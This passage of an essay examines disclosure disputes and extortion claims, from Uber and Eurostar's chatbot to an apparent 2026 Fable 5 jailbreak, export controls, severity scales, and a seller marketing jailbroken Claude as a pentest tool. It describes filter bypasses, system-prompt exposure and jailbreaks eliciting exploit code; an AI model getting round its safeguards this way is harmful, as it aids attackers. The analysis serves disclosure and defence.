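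The hackers would have had a weak argument that Uber's bounty program gave them a claim of right. Its guidelines invited people who got access to an Uber server to report it for an appropriate reward, but even Sullivan's lawyers accepted that the hackers had not followed the guidelines. An invitation to report access is also a poor justification for copying 600,000 people's records and asking for six figures.

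### A jailbreak with no stolen data

Suppose the woman with the jailbreak sends an AI developer the email demanding $50,000 by Friday. The company pays, has her sign an NDA and records the money as a research bounty. Much of this resembles what Uber did, but she used her own account and took nobody's records.

The access ruling would matter much less, because there was no break-in for the company to excuse. Its reasoning would even help her, since if her testing was authorised when she did it, the company could not retroactively withdraw permission because it disliked her price. If she had instead used an employee's stolen password to test an unreleased model, her situation would be close to the Uber case, and a later bounty could not make the access lawful.

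Misprision would still be possible without a break-in. Her threat might itself be a felony, because the federal law on threats to reputation carries up to two years in prison, and any crime that carries more than one year is a felony. An executive who knew that and hid the threat with paperwork that misdescribed the payment could face the same charge as Sullivan. Cariello and colleagues cite an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that silence alone is not misprision, so a company that refuses to pay and deletes the email is probably safe from this charge.

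Obstruction depends on whether an official inquiry is already open. The head of the FTC's investigation acknowledged at Sullivan's trial that federal law imposed no general duty to report security incidents to the agency. A developer can therefore keep a jailbreak private while it works on a fix, as an ordinary embargo requires, without obstructing anything. But if a regulator is already investigating its claims about the chatbot's safeguards, and the developer assures the regulator that they work while paying the woman to keep quiet about a universal jailbreak, it is doing much what Uber did when it vouched for its encryption.

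People whose personal data is stolen also have an obvious interest in being told. State breach laws exist for people like Uber's drivers, so Clark had to look for an exception. A jailbreak found through an ordinary account exposes no one's licence number, so those laws would not normally require the developer to notify anyone. The developer could buy the woman's silence more easily than Uber bought the hackers', and the public would be less likely to find out.

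## Disputed cases and good-faith finders accused of blackmail

Uber treated an extortion demand as a bug report, but companies also mistake bug reports for extortion. Between 2017 and 2025, four companies had public disputes with people who had reported flaws to them, each involving an accusation of blackmail, extortion or hacking. Most of the accusations were weak, but one company had good reason to be angry.

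### Eurostar and Pen Test Partners

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and continental Europe, has a chatbot on its website for general enquiries. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that a researcher at Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found the chatbot's weak safeguards while planning a train trip. Eurostar had not hired the firm but had published a disclosure policy that invited reports from outsiders.

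*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) lists four flaws reported by Ross Donald, who leads the firm's core testing team. One let a user bypass the chatbot's content filter, and another exposed its hidden instructions. The other two were in how the website displayed answers and identified conversations. The chatbot had no access to customer accounts, and Donald's tests exposed nobody else's data.

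Eurostar stated on its *Responsible Disclosure* page, "We do not offer financial rewards", and none of the press coverage mentions a request for one. On the same page, Eurostar promised to deal promptly with proper reports and reserved the right to "deal appropriately with attack and extortion attempts".

Pen Test Partners emailed its report to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and sent a reminder on 18 June, but Eurostar answered neither. On 7 July Ken Munro, the firm's managing partner, messaged Eurostar's head of security privately on LinkedIn. About a week later, the head of security told him to use the disclosure program, which the firm had already done. According to a timeline from The Register quoted in Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, the firm learned on 31 July that Eurostar had no record of its report. Eurostar had outsourced its reporting channel after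 the first email and launched a new form. Donald wondered how many other reports had gone missing in the move.

During the LinkedIn exchange, the head of security suggested that the firm's persistence could count as blackmail. Donald later wrote that blackmail requires a threat, "and there was of course no threat". SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reported that Eurostar eventually acknowledged overlooking the original email. Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December, more than six months after it first reported them.

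In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that it reviews all reports carefully and had promptly addressed any issues found during early testing. That is hard to reconcile with its still having no record of the report after seven weeks, unless its own staff had found the same flaws. Donald could not tell when Eurostar had begun investigating or whether it had fixed everything, although Willing writes that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing. The account of the blackmail remark comes from the finders, and Eurostar neither confirmed nor denied it in the statements City AM printed.

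On the known facts, Pen Test Partners asked Eurostar only for an answer, so this was not blackmail. Even if Munro had mentioned a publication date, Eurostar could not have paid to change it, and he would have been applying the same ordinary pressure as CERT/CC and Project Zero. Eurostar's policy may have encouraged the misunderstanding, since it required finders to keep everything they learned about its systems confidential, with no end date. Although breaking a confidentiality rule is not blackmail, a manager who took this one literally might have seen any hint of publication as misconduct.

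Some people in the field thought the findings hardly deserved the attention. mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems, argued that most were expected behaviour for a language model or sensible improvements, and that one was a low-severity web bug. Anthropic publishes the hidden instructions for its consumer apps, so reading Eurostar's was no great breach. Donald himself had conceded that the issues "weren't desperately serious". A commenter on the forum Hacker News called the report "pretty much just noise", but added that Eurostar should at least have acknowledged it.

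This criticism is largely right about what Pen Test Partners demonstrated. The most worrying possibility was that one customer could reach another's chat, but mldangelo accepts that testing this would have been out of scope. A finder who keeps to the rules may therefore be unable to prove that a flaw is serious. The criticism has no bearing on the blackmail charge, because a trivial report can still be honest. Eurostar could reasonably have left minor flaws for a later update, but it needed only a sentence or two to acknowledge the firm's email.

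### FreeHour and the Maltese students

In October 2022 four computer science students examined FreeHour, Malta's largest student app, which people use to share timetables. They found that anyone could request private data from its servers. "In simple terms, every user is an admin without knowing it," one of them, Luke Collins, said in a BusinessNow.mt article. Another, Giorgio Grigolo, made a change to the app to demonstrate the problem, took a screenshot and changed it back.

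The students emailed FreeHour proof of the flaw and suggested next steps. Two consecutive sentences caused most of the trouble. The first gave FreeHour three months to fix the issues before the students disclosed them publicly, "as is customary". The second read: "We would also be eligible for a bug bounty, as is industry practice." A university lecturer, Mark Joseph Vella, had proofread the email.

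FreeHour released a fix within 24 hours and told the authorities about the students' access. On 12 November the police arrested three of the students, according to the conference talk *There is NO WAY we ended up getting arrested for this* by mixy1, Scerri and girogio. Officers strip-searched them, took their computers and held them in cells. The police questioned Collins when he returned from England, where he was studying for a doctorate. The students faced up to four years in prison and a fine of €23,293.

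The students went to the press five months later. FreeHour's founder, Zach Ciappara, responded with a video, which MaltaToday's *FreeHour insists it never pressed charges against four students* summarises. He said the company had to report the breach under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and that the matter was then for the police to handle. "Our intent was never to get these students in trouble," he said. The GDPR requires companies to report many breaches to a data-protection regulator, but not to the police. A security specialist who spoke anonymously to BusinessNow.mt doubted that FreeHour had needed to report the students to either.

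In August 2024 a list of the planned charges leaked. Dedaub's *Strengthening Legal Protections for White Hat Hackers* translates some of them and suggests the reason for each. Its author is not neutral, since he had taught the students and his firm later hired two of them. He thinks the charge of seeking an illicit gain came from the sentence about a bounty, and a charge of forcing the victim to act came from a polite request that FreeHour promote the students' hacking-competition team. BusinessNow.mt reported that one of the students, Michael Debono, republished the original email because he was tired of people saying the students had requested money.

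In March 2025 Debono, Grigolo and Luke Bjorn Scerri appeared in court accused of unauthorised access, and Grigolo also faced a charge of altering the app. Prosecutors charged Vella as an accomplice for proofreading the email. They did not charge Collins, according to MaltaToday's *Lecturer and three students charged with hacking Malta’s largest student app*. All four defendants pleaded not guilty.

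The extortion theory fails because the students did not tie publication to payment. They would have been free to publish after three months whether or not FreeHour paid them a bounty. Like the 90-day message in the earlier table, their email was ordinary disclosure.

The email was still clumsy. "Eligible" implies an entitlement, though the students cited industry practice rather than any offer by FreeHour. They also put the request right after the deadline, so a founder who had never received such a message could easily read the two sentences as one demand. Adding "whether or not you pay us" to the deadline sentence would have prevented that reading, as would a phone call from Ciappara.

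The access charges were harder to dismiss. Grigolo had altered someone else's app without permission, and good intentions would not change that. The students' best answer was that the change was small, he had reversed it quickly and they had reported it themselves. Ian Gauci, a Maltese lawyer quoted by BusinessNow.mt, argued that magistrates could consider whether the students' actions were necessary and proportionate, even though Malta had no safe harbour for finders.

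No court had to decide the case. The Malta Independent's *Cabinet recommends presidential pardon for students, lecturer charged with hacking* (2025) reported that Malta's Cabinet recommended a pardon within days of the first hearing. On 1 July 2025 the government announced that all four defendants had been pardoned, according to The Malta Independent's *Students, lecturer accused of ethical hacking granted presidential pardon* (2025). The prime minister, Robert Abela, described the pardon as a matter of justice and fairness as well as law. The opposition welcomed it but complained that Abela should have changed the law before the case reached court.

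The students still had to file the pardon in court on 9 September, and an American legal-defence fund gave them $20,000 towards lawyers, BusinessNow.mt reported. In their talk after the pardon, mixy1 and colleagues said it had technically still not ended their court case. They also said the justice minister had warned them that the police would arrest them if they did the same thing again. The government had said in 2024 that a new policy on ethical hackers would lead to a change in the law, according to The Malta Independent's *Public consultation launched for national policy regulating ethical hackers* (2024). The students, however, expected no change for the foreseeable future.

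### Kraken and CertiK

CertiK, a company that checks blockchain software for flaws, found in June 2024 that the American cryptocurrency exchange Kraken would credit customers for deposits they had not completed. Customers could then withdraw the credit as real money, and CertiK's staff withdrew nearly $3 million.

CryptoSlate's *CertiK reveals it found Kraken vulnerability and will return funds* dates CertiK's discovery of the bug to 5 June and the first large withdrawal, of more than 90,000 units of the cryptocurrency Matic, to 7 June. More large deposits and withdrawals followed over the next few days. CertiK reported the bug through Kraken's bounty program on 10 June by this timeline, or on 9 June by Kraken's account in SC Media's *CertiK researchers accused of stealing $3M before reporting crypto bug*. Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, said his team had solved the problem in 47 minutes.

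The two companies then argued about the money. On 19 June Percoco wrote publicly that a researcher had shared the bug with two other people, who used it to make large withdrawals from their own accounts. He compared their employer's conduct to extortion, without naming the company. CertiK identified itself the same day and denied the charge. It complained that Kraken had threatened one of its employees the day before and had demanded repayment without providing addresses for the funds. The Block's *CertiK says it found Kraken's bug and is transferring the funds back* (2024) reported that the repayment was under way. Percoco soon confirmed that Kraken had the money back, apart from a small amount lost to fees, according to Solimano's *Certik Returns $3 Million To Kraken Amid Controversy For Holding Funds ‘Hostage’*.

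Kraken had the strongest grievance of the four companies, because CertiK was holding Kraken's property as well as information about a flaw. A withdrawal of a few dollars would have proved that the bug was real. A tester who wanted to use larger withdrawals to see whether an exchange notices a theft in progress could ask first, or return the money the same day. DL News' *Experts scratch heads over CertiK’s $3m Kraken hack* reported that security researchers openly questioned CertiK's actions.

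That makes the testing improper, but extortion would also require CertiK to have demanded something in return for the $3 million. The two companies gave contradictory accounts of their conversations, and CertiK's quick repayment after Percoco's posts is consistent with both. CertiK may have given up a bargaining position, or it may have been waiting for an address. The missing addresses could explain a delay after 18 June, but they are a poor explanation for why CertiK still had the money more than a week after reporting the bug. Even a valid claim to a bounty would not have entitled it to hold millions of dollars as security.

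### DJI and Kevin Finisterre

DJI, a Chinese drone maker, announced a bounty program in late August 2017, soon after the US Army told its units to stop using DJI equipment. The rewards ranged from $100 to $30,000. According to SecurityWeek, DJI did not make clear which of its systems finders were allowed to test.

Four days after the launch, Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher who specialised in drones, contacted DJI about a severe flaw. The company had accidentally published private encryption keys on GitHub. Synek reported in *Security researcher gives up $30,000 bug bounty* that, by Finisterre's account, DJI said its program covered the flaw. DJI offered him $30,000, the top reward.

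DJI produced its contract only afterwards. DroneXL (2026) reports that the two sides exchanged more than 130 emails and that four lawyers independently described the NDA as "extremely risky" and "likely crafted in bad faith". Finisterre also received what he took to be a threat of action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He gave up the $30,000 and published an 18-page account in November. In response, DJI called him a hacker and accused him of unauthorised access.

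In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2017), DJI admitted sending Finisterre a draft letter from its legal department, but said the letter concerned his unauthorised use of data he had found on its server. It described its terms as standard ones that protected confidential data and gave it time to fix flaws. It said it had continued to negotiate in good faith, and that "he was the one who walked away from the table".

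Both sides agreed that DJI had sent a legal warning and that Finisterre had refused its terms, but they disagreed about whether the terms were reasonable. The order of events favours Finisterre, because DJI advertised a reward, received the report and then asked for a promise that it had not mentioned in the advertisement. DroneLife observed that DJI had offered the NDA "in retrospect". If Finisterre had seen the contract in August, he could have decided not to take part.

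He was also unlikely to be an extortionist, since he turned down $30,000 rather than sign an NDA. He may have gained a reputation by publishing, but not by threatening DJI. DJI's complaint about its server is more serious, and whether it is justified depends on what DJI had allowed before he looked. DJI was partly responsible for the uncertainty because it had launched its program without a clear scope.

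DroneXL reports that several other finders reached the same conclusion about the program and left. DJI seems to have learned from this. Developments Today reports that in 2026 the company paid $30,000 to a man named Azdoufal, who had found that he could control thousands of its robot vacuums.

### Two kinds of mistake

When a company treats an honest finder as a criminal, the finder suffers most. The Maltese students spent more than two and a half years under suspicion before their pardon. Their university distanced itself from them and stopped one from tutoring there. Other people suffer too, because finders who hear of such cases may not report the next flaw they find, as some HackerOne finders had done for fear of legal trouble. The students' case also led Malta to pause its participation in the European Cyber Security Challenge.

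An accusation of blackmail may also damage the accuser. Four modest flaws in a train company's chatbot would normally interest only specialists, but the word "blackmail" made the headlines in SiliconANGLE and Hackread, so far more people heard about the flaws.

Treating a criminal as a researcher costs the company money and can leave its customers uninformed. Uber's drivers heard nothing about the theft of their records for about a year. If Kraken had accepted CertiK's withdrawals as ordinary research and stopped asking for the money back, it could have lost nearly $3 million. This mistake eventually hurts honest finders too, because a company that has paid a thief for "research" is likely to be more suspicious of the next person who claims to be doing research.

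Nobody can tell from public cases which mistake is more common, because cases like Eurostar's will reach the press more often than cases like Uber's. A finder wrongly accused of blackmail has good reason to publicise the accusation, while a company that has paid an extortionist will usually want to hide the payment.

A company can falsely accuse many people of extortion even if its staff are good at recognising it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails that mention a flaw and money, and 50 of them are extortion. The staff correctly accuse 45 of the extortionists, but they also accuse one in five of the honest senders, 190 people, because their emails sound pushy. This means 81% of the people they accuse are innocent. If the staff instead look for a harm that will follow if the company doesn't pay, and they still catch 45 extortionists but wrongly accuse only 2% of honest senders, they make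 19 false accusations and 30% of the accused are innocent. These figures are invented, but false accusations will be a problem wherever honest senders greatly outnumber extortionists.

The companies in these cases also made honest finders look worse than they were. When Eurostar didn't reply, Pen Test Partners had to keep writing and then try a different channel. Each new message adds pressure that is easily mistaken for a threat. Finders have complained of similar silence from AI developers.

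Eurostar made the dispute worse by losing the report. A stranger who knew about flaws in the company's chatbot contacted its head of security on LinkedIn, and Eurostar had no record that the stranger's firm had already handed over the details for free. The suspicion of blackmail was wrong, but the missing record makes it easier to understand. An automatic ticket number sent on 11 June would have let both sides check what had happened.

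DJI set its terms too late, so a simple reward became a negotiation over what Finisterre could say. By then he knew about a severe flaw and DJI was holding his $30,000, so each side could see the other's bargaining as a threat. The Maltese students had even less guidance and relied on what they believed to be industry practice. If FreeHour had published a statement about rewards, even one that ruled them out as Eurostar's did, the students would have had less reason to mention a bounty.

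Kraken had a bounty program, answered quickly and fixed the bug, but it still had to argue in public for the return of its money. Its quick response did make the dispute easier to judge, because nobody could say that CertiK had kept the funds to get Kraken's attention.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily a company can correct them. A company that answers a suspicious email politely can still go to the police the next day, and it loses little by waiting unless the sender is holding its money or its customers' data. Ciappara could not call off the case once FreeHour had involved the authorities, even though he said he had never wanted the students to get into trouble.

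## Why a model flaw can give its finder more leverage

FreeHour and Kraken each repaired their flaw within a day, which left a finder little to threaten them with. A developer can seldom repair a jailbreak that quickly. It can block the text the finder sent and still not know whether the flaw is gone, whether its rivals' models have the same flaw, or how much harm it could do. Each of these doubts gives the finder something to bargain with, although some also make her silence less worth paying for.

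### How a jailbreak differs from a bug

In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives the intuition: people can phrase the same request in endless ways, while a developer can write only so many rules. A developer can still use better defences to make it take longer to find a phrasing that gets through. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

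Repairing a jailbreak also has more side effects than repairing most bugs. A good software patch doesn't affect the rest of the program. Developers often stop jailbreaks with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Making a classifier stricter also blocks more harmless requests, so a finder can cause trouble for paying customers even if the company responds well.

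The same jailbreak may work on competitors' models, as it did in the two cases CERT/CC handled in 2025. The September 2026 CyberScoop podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that then worked on the leading commercial models. A person who searches this way doesn't show up in a developer's records until she tries the jailbreak on its product. She may then have several companies to approach.

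The broker 0DIN gives jailbreaks higher scores when they affect more vendors and models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 in which 25% of the points depend on the share of tested vendors affected and 15% on the share of tested models affected. The rest depend on how many subjects the jailbreak works for and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on one vendor out of five earns half a point for vendors, while one that works on all five earns 2.5. A flaw that affects several companies may not have several willing buyers, though, because each company has some reason to wait for another to pay for the information and share it.

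A jailbreak that works only some of the time can cause a different kind of dispute. Suppose the woman's jailbreak works one time in five. If the company's staff try it five times and the attempts are independent, there is a 33% chance that the model refuses every time, and they could honestly report that they cannot reproduce the flaw. An attacker who can try ten times without being stopped has an 89% chance of at least one success. Both sides need to state how many attempts they made, or they will argue even though each has described the flaw correctly.

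A working demonstration is not enough to judge how severe a model flaw is. A security engineer can usually confirm that a bug lets an attacker read a database. But to judge a chatbot's answer about chemistry, the company needs someone who can tell a dangerous answer from one that sounds confident but is wrong, and who knows what information is already available in a library. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers contest severity, set repair schedules on their own and do not guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so an unknown finder is unlikely to get better treatment.

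These differences help a finder frighten a company, but they do much less to support a claim that paying her will make the problem go away. Other people will discover a jailbreak that is easy to find, and the company can't pay people it doesn't know about to keep quiet. Nor can it check that she has kept no copy of a jailbreak that may be only a paragraph of text. The danger from misuse is therefore a poor reason to pay. A company may still fear the damage a report can do when it reaches someone in authority, as Anthropic experienced in June 2026.

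### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

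CyberScoop reported that internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute did develop a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself.

Soon after the release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure well known for jailbreaks, made the first public claim, announcing that Fable 5 was "liberated" and posting screenshots. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The company reserved the word "jailbreak" for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives real help with a high-risk activity. Many people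 use the word for any trick that gets past a refusal, so Pliny and Anthropic could have agreed on the facts about a screenshot and still disagreed about whether it showed a jailbreak.

A report by Amazon researchers had far larger consequences. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report reached US officials within days of the launch. CNAS writes that the officials had also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had heard of only one.

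At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the company's statement on his blog, ran a script that tested his access every minute, and he lost access at 9:59 that evening. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

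The government called the flaw a jailbreak and attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the flaw immediately and take the model offline. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's first statement described the evidence as verbal and the flaw as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It had reviewed the report and thought the vulnerabilities in it were minor and already known. After two more weeks of testing, it had a stronger argument, which was that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, an attacker who jailbroke Fable 5 in this way gained nothing that models already on sale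 couldn't provide.

Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's bounties and now runs Luta Security. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, like those programmers make when repairing their own code, and had then done several further steps by hand. She did not think Anthropic could meaningfully fix this, because a model that refused such requests would be worse at repairing software. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she considered the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

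Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. But the company had chosen her to read the report, and she had spent years arguing against export controls that restrict defensive work. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, but Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the report. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence about the jailbreak, though they are good evidence of how much defenders valued the model.

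Other people doubted that the order was about a jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's hostility to Anthropic and asked whether national security was the real motive. Axios, which Willison quotes, blamed personality clashes, and one of its sources suggested that a change of attitude might be the solution.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also said that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributed the government's decision to security commitments Anthropic had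 made.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier may seem to prove her wrong about whether the behaviour could be fixed, but Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris soon complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

On the technical question, the evidence favours Anthropic and Moussouris. Anthropic named the weaker models that matched Fable 5, so others can check at least part of its claim. The government's testers also apparently did not think the original safeguards were weak. The Commerce Department may have had unpublished information. It may also have decided to act first and examine the report afterwards because the model was so capable. Either way, a report that now looks minor kept a major product off the market for more than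 18 days.

### What a threat to report is worth

Nobody in the Fable 5 episode asked for money, and Amazon's researchers did nothing resembling extortion. The episode matters here because the next finder can cite it in a threat. Before June, a developer who received an email threatening to tell the government about a jailbreak could expect awkward questions at most. Now the developer knows of a case in which officials acted within days, before they and the developer involved had agreed on how serious the flaw was. Other developers have reason to worry too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

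In a hypothetical case, a company that receives such a threat might earn $2 million a day from its chatbot and estimate a 1% chance that the woman's report will lead it to withdraw the chatbot for 18 days. Its expected loss would be $360,000, much more than the $50,000 she wants.

Paying her would gain the company less than it seems. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would cause the same withdrawal anyway, her silence removes only a tenth of the risk and is worth $36,000, less than her price. She could also take the money and then demand more. And if an official later asks about jailbreaks, the company has to disclose the payment or begin concealing it, as Uber did. The Fable 5 episode has not made paying any wiser, though it has raised the sum that a finder can plausibly demand and may have made frightened executives more likely to give in.

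An anonymous stranger also has less influence with the government than Amazon does. The Commerce Department emphasised that its source was credible and trusted. An email from someone who had just failed to sell the same information for $50,000 would deserve more suspicion, though officials might not know about the failed sale.

The company can weaken the threat by telling the government first. Anthropic has promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the repairs. Once officials know about a flaw, its finder can't use the threat of telling them as leverage. She could still demand money for not going to the press, which would be the familiar threat to the company's reputation.

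This defence depends on the company and the officials agreeing on what counts as significant. In June there was no agreed measure.

### Scales for severity

For nearly two decades, security staff have rated software bugs from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). When a finder calls her bug catastrophic, they can go through each part of the score with her. AI developers had no equivalent for jailbreaks, so a finder could call hers universal and devastating, the company could call it trivial, and neither had to explain how they reached that judgment.

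CNAS published the four criteria mentioned earlier on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It calls them axes and gives each a range:

- Universality: from one request, through many in one field, to several fields.
- Depth: from one exchange, through a longer conversation, to long tasks that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks: from minor or already available material to the means of severe harm that people could not get elsewhere.
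- Diffusion: from one expert team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

CNAS gives no formula for combining these. It wants the government to match its response to the overall risk. The options range from asking for a patch, to limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access. The order against Fable 5 led straight to a cutoff of public access, the most drastic option.

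In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
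- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill he needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily he can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if the developer has no near-term fix, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026) describes two of the company's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a simple database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

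A harmless example makes the two scales easier to compare. Suppose the bookshop has loaded forty detective novels into its chatbot before publication, and all forty go on sale on Tuesday. A customer finds a phrase that makes the chatbot name the murderer in any of them, in a single exchange and on the first try. She tells only the shop, which trusts her to keep the phrase secret. CJS is meant for cyberattacks, so the example treats spoilers as if they were a form of attack.

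| Axis | On Monday | On Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS: universality | Many requests in one field | The same |
| CNAS: depth | One exchange | The same |
| CNAS: unlocks | Endings nobody can get elsewhere | Endings anyone can look up |
| CNAS: diffusion | One person | The same |
| CJS: capability gain | Above zero | Zero, so scoring stops |
| CJS: breadth | High, since it works on all forty | Not scored |
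| CJS: ease of weaponization | High, since it needs no skill | Not scored |
| CJS: discoverability | Zero while she keeps it private | Not scored |
| Result | CNAS: no total. CJS: above CJS-0 | CNAS: no total. CJS: CJS-0 |

A jailbreak's severity can change even when the chatbot's behavior doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same result today adds nothing because every scanner can detect the flaw. On the CNAS scale, only one of the four grades changes, and an assessor has to decide how much that matters.

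A finder can lose her leverage while she is still negotiating, and if she holds out for a better price, she may have nothing left to sell. Something similar happened to cyber jailbreaks in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete software attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but US government testers separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Any jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked only what GLM-5.3 already offered would then have given its user much less added capability.

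The scales make it harder for a finder to overstate a flaw and for a company to understate it. A finder who calls her jailbreak universal has to list the tasks it works on. A company that calls it minor has to name an existing tool that does the same thing, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5, and others can then try that tool.

CJS is weak on this point because its ratings depend so much on the comparison with existing tools. In Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique added little or no capability, so the scale would probably rate it CJS-0 or close to it. About three weeks after the argument began, then, the company published a scale that supports its side. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, because one that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities shouldn't cause an emergency. But the choice of comparison largely determines the result, so a finder has reason to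 want someone other than the developer to make that choice.

Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about ownership and would prefer the scale to belong to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets security standards. OWASP is developing a broader score for AI flaws, though the article's author is a founding member of that project and admits to bias. The article also warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS, citing research that found that choosing which bugs to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, partly because the score doesn't reflect how an organisation uses the software. Likewise, the same jailbreak matters more in a model that can operate a company's servers than in one that answers questions about train times.

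A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score if she posts it online. A threat to publish is therefore a threat to make the flaw more severe. If the company pays according to severity and counts the threat toward the score, it will pay more to people who make threats. It could avoid this by basing the reward on the other three axes and using discoverability only to decide how urgently to repair the flaw.

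The industry has not settled on either scale. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria similar to those in Anthropic's draft.

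### What else a finder can do with a jailbreak

A finder's bargaining power also depends on what she could do instead of selling to the developer. The woman with the jailbreak could post it, as many people do for the attention. Attention is valuable to someone who wants work as a tester, and she can get it even if the developer doesn't agree that the flaw is serious. Pliny's June claim about Fable 5 made the news even though Anthropic rejected it.

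In July 2026 Pliny withheld a universal jailbreak and invited experts to get in touch. Unlike publication, this kept a dangerous text away from strangers. It also differed from coordinated disclosure, because anyone who wanted the details had to ask for them.

Withholding a jailbreak in this way is not extortion, since an invitation contains no demand or threat, but the developer has to guess what the finder wants. The people who reply might be safety researchers, the developer's own staff or buyers with worse intentions, and the finder decides whom to trust. Other finders also learn from the announcement that such a jailbreak exists, which may encourage them to look for it. A finder who wants to avoid suspicion could send the developer the full text on the same day and say so in the announcement. The invitation to outside experts would then be a way to get a second opinion on severity, which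 finders have good reason to want.

The worst alternative is to sell to criminals. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks into a Russian-speaking seller called Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude to a Russian-language forum. By 21 June, Trim had a commercial product that used jailbroken Claude to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim promised a report in under ten minutes and gave the first fifty testers free access. Trim claimed to have built the product with a Claude access key bought from an unofficial reseller for $4.

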